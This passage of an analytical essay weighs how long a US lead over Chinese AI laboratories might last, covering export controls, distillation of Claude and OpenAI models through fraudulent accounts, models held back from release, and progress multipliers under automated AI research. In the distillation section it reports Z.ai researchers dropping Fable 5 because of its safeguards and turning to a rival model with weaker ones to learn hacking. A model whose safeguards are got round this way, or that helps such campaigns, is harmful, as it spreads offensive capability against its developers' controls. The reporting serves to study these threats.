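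### DeepSeek V4 and the case for controls

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, became a test case for the controls. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), three of the think tank's fellows agree that the model trails the US frontier but draw different conclusions.

Chris McGuire thinks the controls are working. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, and US officials said it had trained the model on smuggled Blackwells. McGuire puts the US lead at about seven months and believes that closing the loopholes would stretch it to years. The smuggling shows that the controls hurt Chinese labs but can be evaded, so tightening them should help. Alexander cites a projection for 2026 in which the United States adds 10 times as much compute as China if smuggling continues and 31 times as much if it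 stops. By his rule of thumb, that difference would add 6 to 12 months to the US lead once new chips make up most of the total, bringing it to about 13 to 19 months. A longer lead would also require McGuire's other measures, such as denying China chipmaking tools and access to US models.

Michael Horowitz thinks power will go to the country that puts good-enough AI to use fastest, so he considers the gap at the frontier the wrong thing to watch. V4 is open and at least four times cheaper than its US competitors. His view directly challenges Claim B, because a good-enough model would be of little use against a leader with a decisive advantage. Jessica Brandt, the third fellow, wants sanctions on companies that copy US models.

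Chan raises a different objection, that controls slow Chinese AI now but speed up China's chip industry. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, while Nvidia held at least 90% before 2023. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, so it would have pursued its own chips anyway. The market share doesn't settle the dispute, because Chinese chipmakers can win a large share of a market that their main competitor has had to leave and still produce few chips, as Huawei's output shows. If Chan is right, most of the benefit to China will come in the 2030s.

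### Why the date matters

The AI Futures Project largely accepts this about the 2030s. *Why America Wins* said that China might make significant amounts of its own chips early in that decade, or late in it if the United States enforced its controls strictly. If AI takes over AI research only in the 2030s, the project wrote, "then we agree China will be in a strong position". China's advantage in energy, which a shortage of chips now keeps it from using, would also matter more by then. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone, according to Chan, while US companies worry about finding enough power for their data centres.

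The project has since looked more closely at chipmaking tools. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light. The most precise kind, extreme ultraviolet or EUV, comes only from the Dutch company ASML, and none has reached China. An older kind called immersion DUV can make chips of the 7-nanometre class, which TSMC first produced in 2018. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, estimates when Chinese versions will be in large-scale commercial use:

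| Method | DUV for 7 nm chips | EUV for 5 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| China's industry takes as long as the world's did | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Chinese machines improve as fast as ASML's did | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

The best Chinese DUV prototype of 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took 8 more years to build a machine that could make 7 nm chips, and TSMC began using one commercially 3 years later. At the same pace, China would reach these milestones in 2033 and 2036. These dates are starting points based on one company's history. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked, can hire former ASML engineers and has generous state funding. It could be slower because its suppliers are less experienced and its chip factories have been reluctant to use Chinese machines.

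In July 2026, a state-owned company was reported to have begun making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* compares these figures with ASML's 130 a year. The reported production is a sign of progress, but still far from the large-scale use the forecast is about.

The forecasters' dates for automated research have moved too. In April 2025, Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. AI Futures Project has since published several updates, including one in April 2026 subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By August, the forecasters judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, a company would have an "automated coder", an AI it would rather keep than its human software engineers, in mid-2027.

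A simpler calculation using Kokotajlo's estimates gives a later date, the spring of 2028. He thought AI was making programmers twice as fast, the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, was more cautious in August, giving a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

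In the later *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all expected that in 2027 a company would come to value its AIs more than its entire human research staff. Huawei's output would then still be at most a few per cent of Nvidia's. But these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A slowdown lasting well into the 2030s would give China time to build the chips it lacks.

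## Copying from released models, and models held back

Chinese laboratories are closer to the frontier than you would expect from their computing power alone, partly because they learn from the leaders. If they learn mainly from released models, a US company can lengthen its lead by keeping its best models to itself, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

### How methods and abilities spread

Training methods spread most openly through published papers, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 is the best-known recent example. Researchers who change employers often take unpublished methods with them in their heads. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that a secret about how to train a model may fit into a single sentence.

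Releasing a model also gives competitors information. They can see what it does well, how fast it is and its price, which helps them decide what to try. After OpenAI released o1-preview, competitors knew that long chains of reasoning were worth pursuing.

Distillation goes further, because the competitor trains its own model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. If the teacher gives word w a probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces the sum over all words

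−Σ p(w) log q(w)

Outsiders cannot do this with a model they reach over the internet, because its owner doesn't reveal the probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that they train the student on the teacher's written answers instead. In the formula, p is then 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for all others. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 60% and another 35%, the student learns only which word came out. The student therefore learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

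A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts, write practice problems and clean up training data. AI companies routinely do all of this with their own models, and Google makes its small Gemini Flash models this way. The dispute is about companies that secretly do it with a competitor's models, against the terms of service. Distillation doesn't give them the whole model, as stealing the weights would. Toner describes it as a way to speed up or skip some stages of training.

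### The accusations and the replies

According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told the House China committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US laboratories and had found new ways around OpenAI's defences. Eleven days later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

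Seven Chinese companies appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September. For five of them it gives totals, from which the daily averages below follow:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
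| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In February Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, so DeepSeek made about 80 times as many in two weeks of July.

These totals may overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models'. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges to train its models, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

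The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report. Alibaba did not respond to the state-run Global Times in June, after Anthropic accused it in a letter. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common industry technique and the complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies in September. China's commerce ministry called the US government's version of the charges "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

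Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. A week after Moonshot announced it, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Distillation from Fable 5 is unlikely to explain the whole model, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. That is long enough to influence the last stages of training but not to build a model of that size. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot also sent its requests mostly to the older Opus models. The only company the account describes targeting Fable is Z.ai, which gave up.

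OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. Anthropic has described its evidence in more detail, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't inspect the records. Still, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported distillation campaigns, and large-scale distillation very likely took place. Who was behind each campaign is less certain.

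### How much copying helped

The accusers think distillation helped a great deal. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In a joint advisory in September, quoted by CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency went further and called distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies estimated the effect in months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, and it used the February accusation to argue for export controls.

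Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, treated the lag itself as evidence of distillation in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Mahmood told the House China committee that Chinese models are consistently a few months behind, a pattern that would follow naturally from distillation but would be unlikely with independent innovation. But the lag has been less consistent than that, with Epoch AI's figures ranging from 4 to 14 months. Followers who learned from papers and new employees would also stay a few months behind, and in September 2026 the American companies xAI and Meta trailed by about as much as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

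In February, Lambert guessed in Interconnects that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which meant that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion. He had used about 20 billion for the comparable stage of Olmo 3, an open American model, so this was enough to make a real difference. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. That judgement is now out of date. By the same guess, Alibaba's exchanges between May and July would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

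Lambert nevertheless doubted that distillation was crucial, or that anyone could express its effect in months. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and working out why takes research. More importantly, the best models now need a lot of reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts, which can't be obtained from another company's model.

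This is a good reason to think that copying cannot replace chips, but copying could still bring a large benefit. Reinforcement learning also needs problems and a way to grade the answers, and Anthropic found Z.ai using Claude to write tasks and to judge its models' outputs. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and to research new model designs. A released model gives this ordinary research assistance to anyone with access, and it may be more useful than the copied answers.

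Toner told Congress that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Chan (2026), who testified at the same hearing as Mahmood, said that it does not fully explain their progress. Toner's view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, although it too is a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test. In October the company said that they left distillers with 90 to 99% less data, EconoTimes reports. If other US companies achieve the same reduction and the Chinese lag grows noticeably during 2027, copying mattered a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the same month as Anthropic's statement, too soon to show whether the safeguards had slowed Chinese companies.

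### Methods that Chinese laboratories published

Chinese laboratories have also developed their own methods, mostly to get more out of few chips. Chan lists several, including DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, a step called attention, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons. DeepSeek's method compares each token with only a small selection of the earlier ones. With 2,000 selected each time, the number of comparisons would fall to about 200 million, not counting the work of selecting them. Z.ai has adopted the method.

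Moonshot combined ordinary attention with linear attention, which replaces the comparisons between tokens with a running summary of fixed size. This lets a model handle up to a million tokens with much less memory. Moonshot and Alibaba have also worked on quantization, which stores each of a model's weights less precisely. A model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, though very low precision can make the model worse.

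None of this put a Chinese model at the frontier, but it is not what one would expect from companies that only copy. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Publishing can also help the companies ahead, because OpenAI and Anthropic can use what they find in DeepSeek's papers while keeping their own best methods secret.

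### What US laboratories hold back

The lags so far are all between released models. *AI 2027* is about the models laboratories have internally, which can be considerably ahead of those they have released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though this may not have been the final version. Anthropic released it to a limited group six weeks later, on 7 April. Ordinary customers got nothing comparable until Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, fifteen weeks after employees got Mythos Preview.

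Companies have held back other models too. scaling01 presumed in mid-July that Claude Fable 5.1 had already finished training, and Anthropic released it on 1 September. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did badly on alignment tests. Astra adds less to OpenAI's internal lead than a model its developers trusted would, because it is less useful to them.

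The calculation has to allow for delays on both sides:

lag between internal models = lag between released models + leader's delay − follower's delay

When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it was six months behind GPT-5.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its score was also close to scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's employees had by then been using for eight months. In this case, counting internal models adds two months, unless Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro for some time before releasing it. Other assumptions give different results:

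| Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Months added to the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, as for Mythos Preview's limited launch | None | 1.4 |
| 15 weeks, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | None | 3.5 |
| 15 weeks | 6 weeks | 2.1 |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 0 |

A fair guess is that the leader holds models back two months longer than its Chinese followers, though anything from zero to three and a half months is quite possible. Adding two months would turn the lag of four to eight months in government tests into one of six to ten. The leader's delay comes mainly from one model, which Anthropic held back for an unusual reason, its hacking ability. The followers' delay is unknown, because there is no public record of what DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba use internally. It is probably shorter, because Chinese companies need the publicity of a strong release more than Anthropic does, and scaling01 thinks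 that more thorough safety testing alone could add a month to US laboratories' delay.

### Does holding models back lengthen the lead?

Suppose a follower can only learn from released models and needs four months to match one. The follower is six months behind if the leader releases each model two months after finishing it, and ten months behind if the leader waits six months. The release date makes no difference to a follower that relies entirely on its own research and leaked ideas. Real followers rely on some mix of these sources and released models.

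Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comes closest to testing whether withholding a model keeps competitors from gaining its abilities. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Yet Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking. The warning came almost six months after Mythos Preview's limited launch and just over seven months after Anthropic's employees first had the model. Other testers put GLM-5.3 a little further behind, but keeping Mythos Preview from the public did not keep its abilities out of reach for long.

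Z.ai had help, though. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers first tried to learn hacking from Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and then turned to another US company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A company gains little by holding back its best model if a competitor sells one that is about as good. In the scenario, OpenBrain's US competitors are 3 to 9 months behind, so DeepCent would learn less from their releases. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were about level, so both would have had to hold back their best models to limit copying.

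They also have strong reasons to sell. Sales pay for chips, and Lambert didn't expect any leading laboratory to stop offering access soon. In June 2026 Anthropic tried a compromise between selling a model and holding it back. It announced that a model it was releasing would silently give less help with certain kinds of AI research, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) reported that researchers were outraged and Anthropic withdrew the policy. A company would have more reason to hold its models back if it came to value the research they do more than the income from selling them.

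The main objection is that ideas leak whether or not anyone releases a model. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, and DeepSeek matched the model anyway. Toner lists several thefts. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents that were largely about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US companies. Mahmood adds that insiders believe governments regularly steal the weights of frontier models, but this is hearsay.

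Leaks of this kind limit what a leader gains by holding models back, but they don't cancel it. An idea that fits into a sentence helps a follower most when it is cheap to try, as reinforcement learning was in January 2025, and less when trying it takes a hundred million dollars' worth of computing. A follower without the leader's model also can't use it to help with research, teach its own models or grade their answers, and leaked ideas don't make up for that. So a longer delay before release would probably lengthen the lead, but by less than the delay itself.

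### Whether Chinese companies will keep releasing weights

Chinese companies release their weights because doing so helps them compete from behind. Chan explains that they lack the chips and money to compete with US companies in selling AI as a service, but that developers everywhere will adopt a strong model that costs little or nothing. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Releasing weights also fits Beijing's aim of spreading AI through the economy. But it brings in less income, and the closed American companies earn far more from their models.

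These reasons would weaken if a Chinese company took the lead or got enough chips to serve users worldwide by itself. It would then have something to protect, and competitors would distill its models. The change could easily be gradual, with longer delays before release and weaker public versions. Moonshot already sells access to its new models for 11 or 12 days before it releases the weights, and says it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

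If open releases ended, the best Chinese laboratories would stay as close to the leader as before, and might get closer, since US companies could no longer read their papers. But the best model that anyone can download would fall further behind, and Alexander's "year or two" for open models might come true after all. The lead would also be harder to measure, because CAISI and UK AISI could no longer freely test Chinese models on their own computers.

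## How automated AI research would change a lead

All these lags date from years when people still did much of the research. Claim B, that a lead of a few months becomes decisive once AI systems take over the research, depends on how much more the leader then gets done in a month.

### The progress multiplier

*AI 2027* expresses this speed as a progress multiplier. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines the multiplier as how many times faster a company makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability out of the same amount of compute. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI help.

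| Stage | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Time to the next stage, people alone | Time to the next stage, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best programmer's work, faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's work, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human's | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
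| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task far better than the best human | 2,000 | – | – |

The times are medians, and the 80% interval for the step from 25 to 250 runs from about two weeks to 56 years. The whole forecast assumes that training compute does not grow.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate the figure of 25. The first began with an informal poll, in which six AI safety researchers said that with a tenth of their compute they would work at about 60% of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for researchers at the leading companies, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, so progress becomes 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making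 them all as good as the best, then roughly halved it because identical copies share the same blind spots. This gave 26. A second method, also based on a survey, gave 24. A third, which multiplied a list of separate speed-ups, gave 417, and they set it aside because it felt too high.

Every company's multiplier uses the same baseline, OpenBrain's human staff and compute, and only the AI differs. The scenario's August 2027 multipliers, 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent, therefore compare the quality of their AI. A follower with fewer chips would progress more slowly than its multiplier suggests.

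### Four months behind at two speeds

To see how a multiplier affects a lead, suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly four months later (the numbers here are invented). The gap between them is then what the leader achieved in the past four months. With a multiplier of 1, that is four months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the pace of people working without AI.

Now the leader's multiplier jumps to 10. After t months, for t up to 4, the distance is

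10t + (4 − t) = 4 + 9t months of ordinary progress

The distance between them grows from 4 months of progress to 13, 22, 31 and finally 40. In the fourth month the follower makes the same jump, and the distance then stays at 40. The follower's lag in calendar time is four months throughout. If both then reached a multiplier of 25, that lag would be worth 100 months of progress, or more than eight years.

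Forty months somewhat overstates the change in capability, because the multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growing training compute, which AI research does not speed up directly. Overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast as it is now, and the four-month lag would equal 22 months of progress at the present rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index currently rises about 26 points in 22 months, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

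A real follower would have different chips and would learn some of what the leader knows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would then run at 5 when the leader runs at 10. Gan also assumes that a fixed share of the gap leaks to the follower each month. Adding both assumptions to the illustration from month 4 onwards gives these results at month 12:

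| Follower's compute | Share of the gap that leaks each month | Distance, in months of ordinary progress | Lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | None | 40 | 4.0 |
| A quarter | None | 80 | 8.0 |
| A quarter | 5% | 60 | 6.0 |
| A quarter | 10% | 46 | 4.6 |
| Same as the leader's | 10% | 18 | 1.8 |

Leaks of 10% a month nearly cancel a fourfold disadvantage in compute. If the leader's pace is steady, they also keep the follower's lag from settling above ten months, however fast the leader is. The gap eventually settles where leaks and the follower's own research together match the leader's pace.

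This depends on leaks growing in proportion to the gap. That is plausible for methods the follower can read about or infer from a released model. It is less plausible for knowledge that employees take to new jobs, since making research ten times as fast won't make people change jobs ten times as often. If leaks instead gave a follower with a quarter of the compute a fixed two months of ordinary progress every month, the gap would grow from 40 to 64 by month 12 and keep growing.

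Leaks also help a follower stay close more than they help it overtake. Suppose a follower six months behind keeps pace with the leader, but gets 80% of its progress from leaks. If the leader stops, the leaks dry up as the gap closes, and the follower has to cover more and more of the remaining distance by itself. Gan's formula for a constant pace gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + leaks ÷ own research) ÷ monthly leak rate = ln(1 + 0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 12 months

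so the forward-looking lag is twice the backward-looking one. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no need of leaks would catch up in 4.4 months in Gan's full model. Gan took the six and twelve months from the AI Futures Project's own judgements, so the model works out what those figures imply and is not independent evidence for them.

### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

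The multiplier rises only once in the illustration, but in *AI 2027* it keeps rising because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Ideas also get harder to find, which counteracts this effect.

Kokotajlo and Lifland sum up the balance in a number, r. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the value of the AI's work doubles r times. If r is above 1, progress at a fixed amount of compute accelerates. Their median estimate of r is about 4. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave an estimate of 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Davidson mainly looks at how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this leaves out abilities that the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. They are right that such abilities exist, but nobody has a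 good way of measuring them, so their higher estimate is based mostly on intuition.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model*, which concentrates on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model estimates how long each doubling of the multiplier takes compared with the one before if only taste improves. In the original forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long, so better research taste alone no longer makes progress accelerate. The doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the doubling times shrink at least as quickly as in the original forecast.

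This ratio largely decides what happens to a lead. Take again a follower that is on the leader's path but four months behind, and let the leader's first doubling also take four months:

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Leader's multiplier ÷ follower's, after 5 doublings | After 10 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | About 115 | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 40 months |
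| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 8.7 years |

If a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, the gap in their research ability grows rapidly when that ability takes less and less time to double, and shrinks when each doubling takes longer than the last, even without leaks.

As a forecast, the last row is too slow, because it leaves out the growing compute and better coding that the full model includes. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. In 2026 the forecasters added the time it takes to train a new model on each improvement, which makes the fastest outcomes less likely. Kokotajlo still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, but a year or two later, and he no longer expected any company to lead by as much as OpenBrain does.

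Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the same loop, which it calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes dramatically more capable on existing hardware. It argues that soon after AI can automate the research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Because the process needs no new hardware, it could outpace society's ability to adapt. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, adds loops that run through chip technology and chip production. A software loop favours whoever has the best AI and the most chips when it begins. Hardware loops are slower and favour countries that can build factories quickly, so they would suit a Chinese follower better.

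An estimate from current data suggests that the software loop is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

(return to research effort) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

If the product of the three factors exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more chips, data or staff. They set the first factor at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. They estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. That makes the product about 0.6, though it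 has been rising.

The result is sensitive to the first factor. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With nothing else changed, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below today's 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the threshold is higher.

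A loop that falls short of 1 would not refute Claim B. The forty-month distance in the first illustration required only that both companies eventually reach a multiplier of 10, with no further acceleration. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes a similar point about capability in general. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste. Most of its simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

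### Chips and ceilings

Perhaps the most important difference between these models is how far they assume a huge AI workforce can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

Two simple formulas show the range. Set research labour L and research compute K both to 1, then multiply labour by 1,000.

- If neither input can replace the other very well, output might be 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K), which rises only to 2.
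- If they replace each other more easily, output might be √(L × K), which rises to 32.

A four-month lag equals 8 months of ordinary progress in the first case and about 128 months in the second. *AI 2027* assumes something close to the second case, since its multiplier of 25 comes from a workforce that is 900 times as large when the workers' speed is counted as well as their number.

The first formula also implies that doubling a company's compute almost doubles its output, whereas under the second it adds only 41%. A severe shortage of chips would therefore make a head start in AI less valuable and an advantage in chips more valuable. This would help a second US company with as many chips as the leader, and hurt a Chinese company with far fewer.

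Whitfill and Wu tried to determine which case is closer to the truth in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, since companies buy more of whichever becomes cheaper if it can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to expect a tighter bottleneck. It suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few innovations that work best in very large training runs. Automated researchers could not use many small experiments to discover such innovations with little compute.

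Another objection relies on Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest step limits a whole process. If AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can become at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI can also choose better experiments. If researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, progress doubles even if the experiments take as long as before. This is a good answer for research taste, which they found varies widely even among people. Eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated that a company made up entirely of its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one made up of its median researchers. But Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI will become far better than people at choosing experiments. Training AI to do this is harder than training it to write code, because there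 is seldom a quick way to tell whether a choice was good.

Eventually algorithms must run out of room to improve, and the ceiling determines the largest distance that can ever open between two companies with the same compute. At the tripling of efficiency each year that Cunningham and colleagues assume, the proposed ceilings work out as follows:

| Total improvement still possible | Who proposes it | Years of ordinary algorithmic progress |
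|---|---|---|
| Under 10 times | Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI, for an explosion on fixed hardware | Under 2.1 |
| 10,000 times | Default in GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 times | Default in Davidson's model | 25 |

Under the first of these, algorithms alone could not produce a forty-month lead. A ceiling also makes any such lead temporary. A follower on the same path four months behind reaches the ceiling four months after the leader, and from then on only compute separates them. This leaves aside what the leader does with its advantage in those four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit they put little effort into estimating where the multiplier levels off. They think the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000, but that is still far above anything the sceptics expect.

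### Measured speed-ups in 2026

Current estimates of how much AI speeds up research range from almost nothing to a factor of 8, mostly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 to 1.2 times | Software developers' speed | METR study |
| 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers' productivity | METR survey |
| 1.7 times | Output of all AI research labour | Private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
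| About 1.8 times | Anthropic's AI progress | METR estimate of total progress, and a guess at AI's share |
| 4 times | Productivity of Anthropic's staff | Internal survey, April 2026 |
| 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, since 2024 | Count reported by Favaro and Clark |

METR believes its own estimate of the speed-up is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a great deal were less willing to take part in the study. The two largest figures are probably too high as estimates of how much AI speeds up research, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and AI makes it easy to write more code than a project needs. Even a true fourfold speed-up in coding would speed up research by much less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, the whole job would take 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 times as long, making it 1.6 times as fast.

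The figure of 1.8 comes closest to a progress multiplier, but it is based on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, and it covers only that company.

If AI were already accelerating progress this much, capability scores should show it, but the evidence is mixed. IFP, a policy research group in Washington, notes that Anthropic's recent Mythos models set a new, steeper trend on the company's own benchmarking. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up. Both findings could be true, because Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview and its index follows the whole frontier, where an acceleration at one company could be hard to see.

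Experiments on particular tasks give more dramatic results. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, achieved 23%. Anthropic's models also beat people given the same amount of time at making AI training run faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the companies' own reports show that models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging. These results are consistent with AI already being excellent at research with a clear score to improve, but less reliable when the first step is to work out what went wrong.

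### Chinese models on research-like tasks

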